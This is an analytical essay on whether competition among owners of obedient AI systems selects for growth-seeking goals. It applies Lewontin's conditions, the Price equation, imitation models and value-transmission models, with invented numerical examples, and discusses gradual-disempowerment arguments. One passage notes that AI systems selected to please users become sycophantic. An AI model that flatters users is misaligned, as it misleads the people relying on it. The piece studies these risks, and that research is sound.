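# How owners' goals spread and persist when AI obeys its owners, and what competition selects

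## What would it mean for competition to select among the owners of AI?

Most research on AI alignment concerns whether an AI system does what the people who run it want. Even if every AI system obeys its owners, the world's resources may move towards some owners if they compete and their goals lead to faster growth than others' goals do. Evolutionary biology and the economics of firms offer ways of judging whether such a shift amounts to natural selection and how far it could go.

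In an invented example, four owners each have an equally good, perfectly obedient AI and 100 units of resources (a mixture of money and computing power). They compete for customers and capital, and each earns 20% a year. A family spends half of its return on living well, a charitable foundation gives half away, and a research institute spends half on studying the deep sea. The fourth owner cares only about growth and reinvests everything. This owner holds 44% of the total after ten years and 82% after thirty. The fourth owner's resources grow by 20% a year and each rival's by 10%, so the ratio between them doubles about every eight years. Any lasting gap in growth rates would shift the total toward the fastest-growing owner. The other three also grow richer. After thirty years each has more than seventeen times what it began with, but its share of the total has fallen from 25% to about 6%.

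Each owner here is its AI's *principal*, the person or body whose instructions the AI carries out and whose resources it uses. An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its principal wants. A *goal* is what a principal ultimately wants resources for, and a *strategy* is how the principal gains and uses them. Principals with different goals can share a strategy, which is probably the largest flaw in the simple story. For example, the foundation could reinvest everything for thirty years and give it all away in the thirty-first, and until then its accounts would look just like those of the growth-minded owner.

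Intent alignment determines whom an AI serves, but doesn't limit what that person may want. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a fully aligned system would work towards bad outcomes if the people behind it had thoughtless or malicious goals. Because an aligned AI obeys its owner, differences between owners also lead to different growth rates. The foundation, for example, falls behind because its AI gives the money away when told to.

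*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives one reason to take a world of obedient AIs seriously. According to the paper, the urge to dominate comes from a history of competing for resources, whereas developers and users select AI for satisfying its users, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic. But pleasing people differs from trying to do what they want. An investor, for example, may enjoy hearing that a bad investment is sound. Universal obedience is therefore still an assumption, though a useful one for isolating the effects of competition. Owners do compete for resources, so if that kind of history produces competitive drives, it could produce them in owners too.

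### Lewontin's conditions, applied to owners

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). As long as all three hold, the population evolves.

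For owners, variation means that principals want different things. Differential fitness means that what they want affects how fast their resources grow. A principal's fitness is the factor by which the resources under that principal grow in a period, such as the 1.2 and 1.1 above. Heritability means that whoever holds the resources next, or whoever imitates the holder, wants something similar.

Lewontin's account can plausibly be applied to owners, because he left the mechanism of inheritance open and named culture as one possibility. A will, a company's charter or a standing instruction to an AI could all qualify. He also denied that scarcity is essential. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. The four owners are in much the same position, since all of them are getting richer.

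His wording is too strict in one respect, because the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the example of a generation in which tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families. The next generation is taller even if height no longer brings any advantage. Likewise, an heir can inherit a love of growth together with a fortune, and the goal has then spread whether or not it still brings an advantage. The resemblance can also be loose. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations, which is a much easier condition for a founder's successors to meet than faithful copying.

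Growth per period is a better measure than the number of successors each owner leaves, because that number doesn't reflect how quickly the successors appear. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. The number of offspring per individual is the same, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, or about 1.41, so A takes over.

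Competition can select among owners even when they choose deliberately. The economist John Commons suggested in 1934 that selection excludes choice and will unless someone is selecting on purpose. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) reject this in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. Managers' deliberate decisions can bankrupt firms without anyone deciding which kinds of firm will survive. But owners who foresee the selection pressure may act to cancel it.

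### Removing owners and producing successors

The population geneticist George Price defined selection broadly enough to cover both moths and firms. In the version that Hodgson and Knudsen quote, the definition begins with a set of things, each of which has some property and is present in some amount. Selection on that property is the production of a corresponding later set in which the amounts are non-randomly related to the property. In the example, the property is the owner's goal and the amount is the owner's resources, so selection can occur without any owner being born or dying.

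Two different processes fit the definition. In *subset selection*, the later set is what remains of the earlier one. For example, when a wolverine kills the slowest reindeer, the average speed of the herd rises. Similarly, when a shakeout bankrupts some of the firms in an industry, the survivors differ on average from the original firms. In *successor selection*, the survivors also produce new members that resemble them imperfectly. For example, dark moths on sooty trees escape the birds and leave more offspring, which also vary. *Underqualified* (Hodgson and Knudsen 2011) introduced the term "successor selection" for what Price had called Darwinian selection.

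Hodgson and Knudsen note that subset selection could change a population of firms within days. It need not improve anything, since a dictator who closes the most efficient firms is also selecting. Each round removes variation without adding any, so the process stops when one member or none is left. Strictly, their account covers only cases in which members disappear. In the example all four owners stay in business, but the same limit applies, because competition among them never adds a fifth goal.

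*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Karen Neander, in which beads are poured through a stack of increasingly fine meshes and only the smallest reach the bottom. The last mesh alone would have given the same result, even though the process looks like gradual refinement. A century of bankruptcies among a fixed set of owners would filter them in the same way.

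Change accumulates when new variants keep appearing and build on what has already succeeded. Arthur shows how much this matters with a puzzle from Richard Dawkins, in which random letters have to match a 23-letter line from *Hamlet*. At one guess per second, guessing the whole line afresh each time would take about 10²⁵ years, while keeping each correct letter once found would cut this to about ten minutes. For an alphabet of *b* letters and a line of length *L*, the expected number of guesses is $b^L$ for blind guessing and at most about $bL$ for the cumulative search. Evolution and markets have no target line, but in both, small retained steps can reach results that selection among existing variants would practically never produce.

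Subset selection works on a fixed set of owners with fixed goals, so the most it can do is leave the world under the control of the owner whose goal most favours growth, which might be bad enough. Succession adds the risk that goals nobody holds today could emerge. For example, a founder might want growth in order to support a family, an heir might keep pursuing growth but reduce the support, and a later manager might treat the remaining payments as a cost. Whether real successions go this way is an empirical question.

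Arthur adds that even a single entity, with no successors, can accumulate gains if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and variation stays below an *error threshold*, beyond which the entity loses old gains faster than it can build on them. A foundation that never dissolves but keeps revising its purpose could meet these conditions. The threshold also limits how loosely successors can copy goals. If they chose their goals afresh, they would preserve no earlier gains, just as perfect copying would supply nothing new.

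A *replicator* is something that gets copied. The philosopher David Hull defined an *interactor* as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, which reports Hull's definition, the genes that make some deer swifter are the replicators, and the deer that carry them are the interactors. (Biologists use "unit of selection" for both roles, and in other senses.) A firm is a plausible interactor, but what it replicates is less clear. Hodgson and Knudsen propose routines, an organisation's settled ways of doing things. Routines are closer to strategies than to goals. *Drift* is change in the mix of traits that comes from chance and not from the traits themselves, as when an avalanche buries the fast deer for reasons unrelated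 to their speed.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that competition selects among the goals of AI owners can now take a form that evidence could count against. Assume that every AI has intent alignment. Then:

1. Owners' goals differ.
2. Some of those differences affect how fast the owners' resources grow.
3. Owners pass their goals on, to later holders of the resources or to imitators, closely enough for the differences to last.
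4. The effect of these differences outweighs chance.
5. Owners do not adapt in ways that cancel the effect.

If all five hold, goals that favour growth will come to direct a rising share of the world's resources.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the others are open to doubt. The second requires the goal itself to cause the growth. An owner who wanted growth but did well because of cheap electricity is no evidence for it, and Hodgson and Knudsen warn against inferring selection from survival rates alone. Competition can still select among owners if the third is false, because an owner that lasts for centuries needs no heir. The fourth looks weak when there are few owners, because with only four, one failed data centre could decide the outcome.

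The fifth premise faces a sociological objection. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that recent scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them carry on as before while society slides towards catastrophe, with no serious opposition, although history has many examples of organised resistance and reversed trends. The same objection applies to the four owners, whose spending habits never change in thirty years of falling behind. It does not show that a reaction would be strong enough or come in time, but anyone who holds the fifth premise needs to give a reason for it.

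### Is intent alignment enough?

A dispute from 2025 turns on much the same assumptions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaced them in each, without any AI seizing power. Aligning each system with the intentions of its designers would not be sufficient, in their view, because competition would displace those who kept humans involved in favour of those who did not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains a compact version of the worry: those that do not prioritise accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which may threaten catastrophe even with an aligned system. (The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a separate argument about selection on AI systems themselves.)

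Critics accept much of the competitive pressure but expect a different outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that, without misalignment, power would concentrate among humans. People who own capital would still receive income from it after wages had vanished, and their AIs could invest it as well as anyone's. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably coordinate. Davidson guesses that, if technical alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also asks how strong the selection for "compete viciously" is compared with each leader's selfish reasons for staying in control, and he finds no concrete answer in the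 paper he is responding to.

That demand seems fair, and it applies to the second and fifth premises. Yet his expected outcome is compatible with selection among owners. In the example, every unit of resources has a human principal in charge throughout, and 82% of the units still end up serving one of the four goals. Davidson's essay contains a small model of how this might happen, in a scenario with somewhat misaligned AI that he builds to give the opposing view its best chance. Sensible people who dislike how AI is being used start fewer AI companies, so their share shrinks. Those who do join in adjust their beliefs until their conduct seems reasonable to them. Only the shrinking share is selection. The owners who adjust their beliefs are changing their own minds, which would shift the mix of goals in the same direction even if every owner's resources grew at the same rate.

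## How much of a change in owners' goals is due to selection?

Devotion to growth can become more common among owners through selection or, as in Davidson's scenario, because some of them change their minds. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

### The Price equation

The equation compares a population at the start and end of a period. Here *i* stands for any one owner, and a prime (′) marks a value at the end.

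- $x_i$ is the owner's capital at the start, and $x_i'$ is the capital that this owner or its successors hold at the end.
- $s_i$ is the owner's share of all capital at the start, and $s_i'$ is the share of the owner or its successors at the end.
- $w_i = x_i'/x_i$ is the owner's fitness, the factor by which its capital grows.
- $\bar w = \sum_i s_i w_i$ is the factor by which all capital together grows.
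- $z_i$ is the owner's trait at the start, here a score from 0 to 1 for devotion to growth. $z_i'$ is the average score of whoever holds that capital at the end, and $\Delta z_i = z_i' - z_i$.
- $\bar z = \sum_i s_i z_i$ is the average score at the start, with each owner weighted by its capital.

Biologists usually give each individual equal weight. For owners, it makes more sense to weight by share of capital, because an owner with half the world's capital matters more than one with a thousandth of it. Economists weight firms in much the same way. For example, Andersen's *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* uses each firm's share of an industry's capital.

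The derivation takes a few lines. The change in the average score is

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i s_i' z_i' - \sum_i s_i z_i .$$

Replacing $z_i'$ with $z_i + \Delta z_i$ and collecting terms gives

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i (s_i' - s_i)\, z_i + \sum_i s_i'\, \Delta z_i .$$

An owner's final share is its initial share times its growth relative to everyone's, so $s_i' = s_i w_i/\bar w$. Substituting this gives

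$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_i s_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w} - 1\right) z_i + \sum_i s_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\, \Delta z_i = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right).$$

The ratio $w_i/\bar w$ is the owner's *relative fitness*. Its capital-weighted average is 1, so the preceding sum becomes a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together across the population. E stands for the capital-weighted average.

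The covariance is the *selection term*, which is positive when owners with high scores grow faster than average. The other part is the *transmission term*, the average change of score within each line of owners, weighted by how much that line has grown. It covers both an heir who differs from the founder and a founder whose own goals change. Economists tend to call this term the innovation or learning effect. Andersen also includes imitation and random drift in it, so it covers every source of change except differences in growth.

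The selection term also equals a slope times a variance, $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$. The slope $\beta$ is how much relative fitness rises with each unit of the trait, and the variance is how widely owners differ in that trait. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, describe the variance as the fuel of selection and the slope as the intensity with which selection uses it. If every owner had the same score, differences in their growth rates could not change the average.

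### Three owners and an heir

Suppose that three owners hold all the capital, and that the one most devoted to growth starts with the least.

| Owner | Share at start | Score | Growth factor | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 43.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 31.0% |
| C | 20% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 25.9% |

The average score starts at 0.43, and total capital grows by a factor of 1.16. If nobody's goals change, the average ends at about 0.474, so selection has raised it by 0.044. Across these three owners, an extra 0.1 on the score goes with about 7 percentage points more growth.

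If C dies at the end of the period and leaves everything to an heir who scores only 0.5, the transmission term is about −0.103, because the heir holds 25.9% of the capital and scores 0.4 less than C did. This lowers the average by more than twice what selection added, so it ends near 0.371, well below where it began. Even an heir who scored about 0.73, still much keener on growth than B, would have cancelled the gain from selection.

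C living longer would not help much. After five periods at the same growth rates, C holds 55% of the capital and the average has risen to 0.665. If the same heir then takes over, the average falls to 0.446, close to where it started, because selection has moved capital to the owner whose succession matters most. An heir could also be keener than C, but the scale ends at 1, so an heir can fall much further below C than rise above.

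A score can't capture the difference between goals as unlike as studying the deep sea and living well. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation for traits that are categories, which tracks the whole distribution of types instead of an average. If A, B and C have three different goals, selection alone moves the goals' shares of capital from 50, 30 and 20% to about 43, 31 and 26%. If C's heir has adopted B's goal, that goal now directs 57% of the capital and C's goal has disappeared. Mann, like Price, sorts later members by ancestor and not by what they have become, so the heir's capital still belongs to C's line. The conversion therefore counts as transmission, although B's goal has gained as much as if B's own capital had grown to 57% of the total.

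The trait can also be fitness itself. If successors are perfect copies, the transmission term vanishes and the average growth factor changes by $\mathrm{Var}(w)/\bar w$, which cannot be negative. This is a version of the statistician R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, average growth would rise from 1.16 in this period to 1.19 in the next. If copying is imperfect, average growth can fall. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris 2026) gives the extreme case, a single line of programs in which each designs one successor. There is no selection because there are no other lines, and fitness can decline to zero. The same would apply in a world with only one family fortune.

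### Divisions within firms, and firms within holdings

An owner's capital is rarely a single lump. It may lie in several firms, each with several divisions, and selection can act at each of these levels. The equation extends to them by a neat trick. Let *g* stand for a group, with growth factor $w_g$ and average score $z_g$, and multiply the equation by $\bar w$:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_g, z_g) + \mathrm{E}(w_g\,\Delta z_g).$$

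The quantity $w_g\,\Delta z_g$ has the same form as the left-hand side, only for one group. So the same equation holds for it, with the covariance now taken over the members *i* of that group:

$$w_g\,\Delta z_g = \mathrm{Cov}_g(w_{gi}, z_{gi}) + \mathrm{E}_g(w_{gi}\,\Delta z_{gi}).$$

Putting this into the equation above gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w_g, z_g)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w_{gi}, z_{gi})\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{E}_g(w_{gi}\,\Delta z_{gi})\big]}_{\text{transmission}} .$$

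Dividing by $\bar w$ gives the change in the average. Part of what looked like transmission at the level of groups is selection within them, and we can repeat the same step for divisions, teams and individuals.

Selection between firms and selection within them can have opposite effects. Andersen shows this for groups of people who either cooperate or exploit those who do, and his reasoning also applies to divisions of firms. Suppose two firms have equal capital. Divisions that share tools and customers with the rest of the firm hold 80% of the capital in the first firm and 20% in the second. The other divisions hoard, benefiting from what is shared without contributing, so they grow faster. In the first firm, hoarding divisions grow by a factor of 1.5 and sharing divisions by 1.4. In the second, the factors are 1.1 and 1.0. Sharing divisions therefore hold a smaller fraction of each firm's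 capital than before, but their fraction of the two firms' combined capital rises from 50% to 52.8% because the first firm grows faster. Selection between the firms adds 4.1 percentage points, and selection within them subtracts 1.3. A firm whose divisions all behave alike has no internal variance, and so no internal selection.

The same applies to an owner who runs firms under different mandates. In another invented case, owners D and E each own a hospital company and a chip maker, and both move profits from the chip maker to the hospital company.

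| Firm | Score | Capital at start | Capital at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's hospitals | 0.2 | 25 | 30 |
| D's chip maker | 0.6 | 25 | 25 |
| E's hospitals | 0.4 | 25 | 35 |
| E's chip maker | 0.8 | 25 | 30 |

The average score fell slightly, from 0.5 to 0.492. Selection between the owners raised it by 0.008, since E is keener on growth and grew faster. Selection within their holdings, which consists entirely of the owners' decisions about where to put their money, lowered it by 0.017. These decisions still count as selection in Price's sense, and Andersen accepts that selection may be deliberate at some levels and closer to natural selection at others. The difference matters a lot for the argument about AI owners, because here the owners' spending decisions had a larger effect than the competition between them. Someone with data only on whole holdings would have attributed the 0.017 to a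 change in the owners' goals.

These figures depend on sorting the firms by owner. If one sorts the same four firms by industry, the between-group and within-group figures swap exactly. Selection between industries lowers the average by 0.017, because hospitals grew faster than chip makers, and selection within each industry raises it by 0.008. Andersen points out that the equation would still hold if one grouped firms by the first letter of their names, so one needs a theory to decide which grouping is meaningful. For owners, grouping by who controls the money seems the natural choice, though this may be hard to apply when control is shared or disputed.

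### What economists have done with it

Evolutionary economists study an industry as a population of firms with different ways of working, some of which grow at the expense of others. Andersen, following the economist Stanley Metcalfe, says they were using Price's equation long before they knew it. Metcalfe (2004), in *Accounting for Evolution*, presents the equation alongside two other sets of accounts, one for growth and one for competition, as tools for tracking how populations of economic activities change. Knudsen (2004), in *General selection theory and economic evolution*, asks what variety and continuity have to mean if selection is to operate in an economy, and what part habits and routines might play.

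The applied work has mostly concerned productivity. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, shows that the method most economists use to divide productivity growth into shifts between firms and improvements within them is a slightly modified version of Price's equation. He then applies the multilevel form to Danish firms between 1992 and 2010, measuring size by employment. The choice of levels matters as much in these data as in the invented case. Between 1993 and 1997 Danish labour productivity grew by 0.81%. When Holm treats all firms as one population, selection among them contributes 0.23 percentage points. When he sorts them by industry, selection within industries contributes 1.88 points and selection between industries subtracts 1.98. Workers were moving to the more productive firms in each industry, while the economy was shifting towards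 industries with low output per worker. These effects nearly cancel, so the single-population calculation shows little of either.

Holm also adds separate terms for new firms, which have no predecessor, and for firms that vanish. Each of these firms contributes according to how far it lies from the starting average. An equivalent of a new firm among owners would be an AI founder who inherits nothing from anyone in the earlier population. If such a founder held a tenth of all capital at the end of the three-owner example and scored 1.0, the founder's entry would add 0.057 to the average, more than selection among A, B and C did.

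In biology the transmission term is usually many times smaller than the selection term. For productivity it's often the other way round, according to Andersen and Holm, who warn against reading this as proof that selection hardly matters in economies. Firms may be the wrong unit, since it is particular routines that succeed or fail. Also, much of the improvement inside firms is probably a response to competition. If a manager sees rivals gaining ground and reforms the business in time, the improvement counts toward the transmission term, even though selection pressure prompted it. Owners could react in the same way. If A sees its share shrink and decides to care more about growth, that decision won't be counted as selection. So a small selection term is weak evidence that competition doesn't change owners' goals.

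The slope may also change. Andersen notes that in a standard model of competing innovators by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, selection weakens as an industry becomes concentrated, because firms with large market shares hold back investment to protect their profits. An owner who is far ahead might slow down for the same reason.

### Traits that travel together

Selection on one trait moves every trait that goes along with it. Animal breeders know this well, as they often get features they never wanted together with the one they bred for. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016), in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*, bring the biologists' treatment of the problem to firms. With two traits and no change within firms, the average of trait 1 changes by

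$$\Delta\bar z_1 = \beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \beta_2 \mathrm{Cov}(z_1, z_2).$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the effect of trait 1 on relative fitness when trait 2 is held fixed, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of trait 2 when trait 1 is held fixed. The variance term is direct selection on trait 1, and the covariance term is indirect selection on it through trait 2, which can be larger.

Suppose some owners want to settle Mars. Rockets cost money, so the wish slows their growth a little, and direct selection lowers the wish's average strength by 0.02. But these owners also happen to reinvest more of their profits than others do, which raises the average by 0.04. The wish spreads, even though each owner who has it would grow faster without it.

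Holm and colleagues demonstrate the effect by simulation. They generate 100 firms with three traits and make growth fall with trait 1 and rise with the other two. When the traits are drawn independently, the average of trait 1 falls as expected, by 0.376 in a typical run. When traits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95, the average barely moves in most runs, and in one run it rises by 0.079, although trait 1 itself still reduces growth. In the published numbers for that run, the direct effect of trait 1 (about −0.53) and the indirect effect of trait 2 (about +0.50) nearly cancel, and a chance correlation with trait 3 accounts for the rest of the change. Because the firms are artificial, the simulation shows only that this can happen, but that is enough to show that one cannot tell from a goal's rise or fall alone whether competition favours it.

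Goals may well be among the traits that complicate selection on productivity. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) note in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, an earlier draft of this work, that researchers have often failed to find the simple pattern of the most productive or profitable firms expanding. One explanation they discuss is that firms differ in how much they want to expand. An excellent business whose owner is content with its size will lose market share to a mediocre one whose owner reinvests everything. That would be an example of the second premise of the argument about AI owners, that differences in goals affect growth. However, this is only a proposed explanation, and the draft does not measure what any owner wanted.

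The main difficulty with treating the selection term as a cause is that the covariance between devotion and growth would be exactly the same if C owed its success to cheap electricity. Hodgson and Knudsen call a difference in outcomes, whatever its cause, *sorting*. The two-trait formula holds other traits fixed, but only those that someone has measured. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues have objected that the covariance in Price's equation has no proper basis in probability theory. Andersen and Holm reply that it describes a complete census and is not an estimate from a sample. That answers the objection, but a description of three owners in one period doesn't show whether the pattern would appear again.

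### What the accounts leave open

The equation is an identity, true of any set of numbers, so it cannot be used by itself to forecast anything. Predicting next year's average requires next year's growth factors and heirs, which nobody knows. Price meant the equation mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas. Andersen would use it only for short periods, because the conditions that decide who grows change. Selection favours those who expand quickly while there is plenty of room, and later those who can survive in a crowd.

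The share of a change attributed to selection also depends on the length of the period measured. Danish productivity rose by 16.8% between 2000 and 2008. When Holm treats this as a single eight-year step, selection among firms within industries contributes 4.8 percentage points and learning inside firms 4.9. When he adds up eight one-year steps, selection contributes 17.2 points and learning subtracts 3.7. The eight-year calculation counts a firm's growth as selection only to the extent that it correlates with productivity in the first year, even though firms' productivity changes after that. Similarly, if a firm's owners became devoted to growth in year two and the firm then expanded, its contribution would count mostly as transmission over a decade but mostly as selection year by year. Both methods are valid, so a claim that "most" of a change was due to selection is hard to interpret without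 knowing the interval.

Mergers cause a worse problem, because the merged owner has two parents. Suppose that in the example of A, B and C, A and C merge just before the end of the period into one owner with C's score of 0.9. The average jumps from 0.43 to 0.776. Andersen and Holm suggest dividing a merged firm between its parents according to their sizes at the start. By that rule, selection accounts for 0.001 of the rise and transmission for the rest. If we instead credit each parent with the capital it brought to the merger, selection accounts for 0.044, as before. If we treat C as a buyer that grew fourfold and A as leaving no successor, selection accounts for the entire rise of 0.346.

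Price's definition allows all three rules. As Hodgson and Knudsen reproduce it, a successor may consist of the same material as the original, derive directly from it, contain a replica of it, or have "some other special close relation" to it. If C's people take charge and A's have no further say, the third rule seems the most natural for tracking whose goals direct the capital. If the two sides share control, any rule will be partly arbitrary, and so will the share of the change we attribute to selection.

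## Do competitors, heirs and new managers copy goals, or only methods?

In the example of A, B and C, one heir with milder ambitions undid everything selection had achieved. Whether real successions and imitation work this way depends on what people adopt from one another. Rivals can copy an owner's methods, children can inherit the owner's money, and hired managers bring habits they learned elsewhere. In each case, the methods of getting rich may spread without the goals the wealth was meant to serve.

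### Copying the most profitable rival

*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) studies a fixed number of firms that sell the same product and choose only how much to make. Each firm usually copies whatever has worked best and occasionally tries something at random. In the long run they all produce the competitive output, at which the price is no higher than the cost of making one more unit. None of the firms aims for this output, and it leaves them with no profit.

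Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, use a version of the market in which three firms have no production costs and the price is 120 minus their total output. A cartel would have each firm make 20 units. Suppose one firm makes 5 more units and the others copy it, and then this happens again.

| Output of each firm | One firm moves to | Its profit | Each rival's profit | Each firm's profit once all have copied |
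|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 1,375 | 1,100 | 1,125 |
| 25 | 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 30 | 35 | 875 | 750 | 525 |
| 35 | 40 | 400 | 350 | 0 |

All three firms sell at the same price, so the one that sells most earns most, and imitators copy whichever firm earns most. In the third row, the expanding firm's earnings fall from 900 to 875, but the others still copy it because theirs have fallen to 750. The process stops at 40 units each. A firm that cut back to 35 would earn 175 while its rivals earned 200, so it would copy them and go back to 40. Firms that worked out their own best response would have stopped at 30, the *Cournot equilibrium*, where no firm can gain by changing its output alone.

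The result is fragile. Apesteguia and colleagues give one firm slightly lower fixed costs, which don't depend on output. That firm can move away from the competitive output in small steps and still earn the highest profit, so the others copy it. If its cost advantage is 50 and it moves half a unit at a time, it can lead every firm from 40 units down to 21, close to what a cartel would choose. The imitators can't tell that its higher profit comes from its lower fixed costs. Owners who copied a rival with cheap electricity would make the same mistake.

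The fragility did not appear in the laboratory. The researchers put 45 students into groups of three for 60 rounds. They did not tell the students how their choices determined their earnings, but showed each player what the other two had chosen and earned. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points each round. Simulated imitators earned over 35% more when one of them had such an advantage, but the students did not. They produced 34.1 units on average without the bonus and 34.7 with it, and profits were about 40% below the Cournot level in both cases. The most common choice was 40.

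Neither the model nor the experiment can show whether imitation spreads goals as well as strategies, because the firms in the model have no goals and only follow a copying rule, and the students wanted money throughout. I think methods should still be much easier to copy than goals, since an owner can often see what a rival does and how well it pays, but can rarely see what the rival wants the money for.

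Copying methods would still change how selection works. A better method gives its inventor a lead only until others copy it. After that, owners' growth rates differ mostly because of what they do with their returns, which depends on goals such as charity or luxury.

### Why organisations come to look alike

Organisations copy more from each other than what they produce, often for reasons unrelated to profit. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, a reprint of the sociologists' 1983 article) argues that the state and the professions now drive bureaucracy more than markets do. It describes three pressures. *Coercive* pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on, such as a government that funds it. *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who don't know what works will copy someone who seems to. *Normative* pressure comes from professions, whose members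 learn similar ideas of how to do things properly and take them to the organisations that employ them.

*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells an example that involved all three. The New York public television station WNET faced deep cuts in government funding in the Reagan years and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, and consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. It came to look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compare consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed because they spread a few organisational models across the country.

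These pressures matter most where selection is weak. In his lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) grants that fierce competition on performance will by itself make organisations in the same niche alike. His own account covers other cases, such as those where nobody can predict success. So if AI owners came to resemble each other, that alone would be poor evidence that competition had selected them.

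Organisations may also adopt a new formal structure or policy without changing how they work. Sociologists call this *decoupling*, and it lets an organisation look respectable while working however it finds efficient. A company that adds "benefiting humanity" to its charter because its rivals have done so may be doing this. Sometimes, though, practice changes later. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) reviews a study of employment equity laws in which organisations first changed their structures and later changed what they did.

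There is less evidence that organisations converge than the theory's fame suggests. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, most studies assume convergence and examine how a particular practice spread. Those that test it disagree. One found that British public organisations mostly complied with what was expected of them but converged much less on a common practice. Another found that American colleges' programmes grew more varied as the field matured. It's also unclear what has to become similar for the theory to be right, and hardly any of this work measures what an organisation is ultimately for.

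### Parents and heirs

Rich families pass on their fortunes fairly reliably, but they are much less reliable at passing on their reasons for having them. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier devised the standard model of how parents pass on values. In it, parents judge their children's lives by their own values, so they put effort into teaching the children those values. If that fails, the child picks up the values of someone outside the home.

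Suppose that a fraction *q* of families care about growth and the rest about comfort. Growth-minded parents succeed at home with probability $d_g$ and comfort-minded parents with probability $d_c$. A child of growth-minded parents then ends up growth-minded with probability $d_g + (1-d_g)q$, because the outside influence may happen to agree with the parents. A child of the others ends up growth-minded with probability $(1-d_c)q$. Adding up both kinds of family gives the fraction in the next generation:

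$$q' = q + q(1-q)(d_g - d_c).$$

The growth goal spreads if growth-minded parents pass on their values at home more often than other parents do. How hard parents try depends on how common their values already are, because parents in the majority can rely more on neighbours to pass them on. In a simple version, parents put a value *V* on having a child like themselves, and the effort needed to succeed at home with probability *d* reduces their payoff by $d^2/2$. If *q* is the fraction of families that are growth-minded, the best choices of *d* are $d_g = V(1-q)$ for growth-minded parents and $d_c = Vq$ for the others. If *V* is 0.5 and *q* is 20%, growth-minded parents succeed at home 40% of the time and the others 10%, so *q* rises to 24.8% in a generation. It keeps rising towards one half, and would fall towards one half if it started higher, so neither goal dies out.

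This version of the model counts families equally, however much they own, which makes a large difference when one of them is very rich. In the earlier example of four owners, the growth-minded owner held 82% of all resources after thirty years. Suppose all four then die, *V* is 0.5, and a quarter of the families whose values the children might pick up are growth-minded. The growth-minded owner's child has a 53% chance of sharing the parent's goal, and each of the other heirs has a 22% chance of adopting it. On average, growth-minded heirs then hold only 47% of the resources. If the heirs instead mix with the rich, and encounter values in proportion to the wealth of the families that hold them, the figure is 77%. So the people heirs mix with could matter more than what their parents tell them. These numbers are invented, but I think the contrast would hold with more realistic ones.

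Surveys can measure how closely children resemble their parents, but they more often cover willingness to take risks, trust in strangers or political views than what someone would do with a fortune. Children who resemble their parents in risk-taking would mostly have inherited a strategy rather than a goal, since they can take similar risks for entirely different ends. Partial resemblance also fades quickly. If children keep half of their parents' distance from the average, grandchildren keep a quarter and great-grandchildren an eighth, unless something renews the resemblance.

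An heir to a business has a further choice, because selling it separates the method from the goal. The buyer gets the firm with its routines, and the heir's own wishes direct the proceeds. An heir who stays on may keep the routines and run them for a new purpose, which outsiders could easily miss. (Founders can try to prevent both with trusts and charters.)

### Executives who take their style with them

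Hired managers run most large firms, and firms copy each other partly by hiring each other's people. In one study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, an elite bank imitated the practices of prestigious firms and of firms it had recruited executives from.

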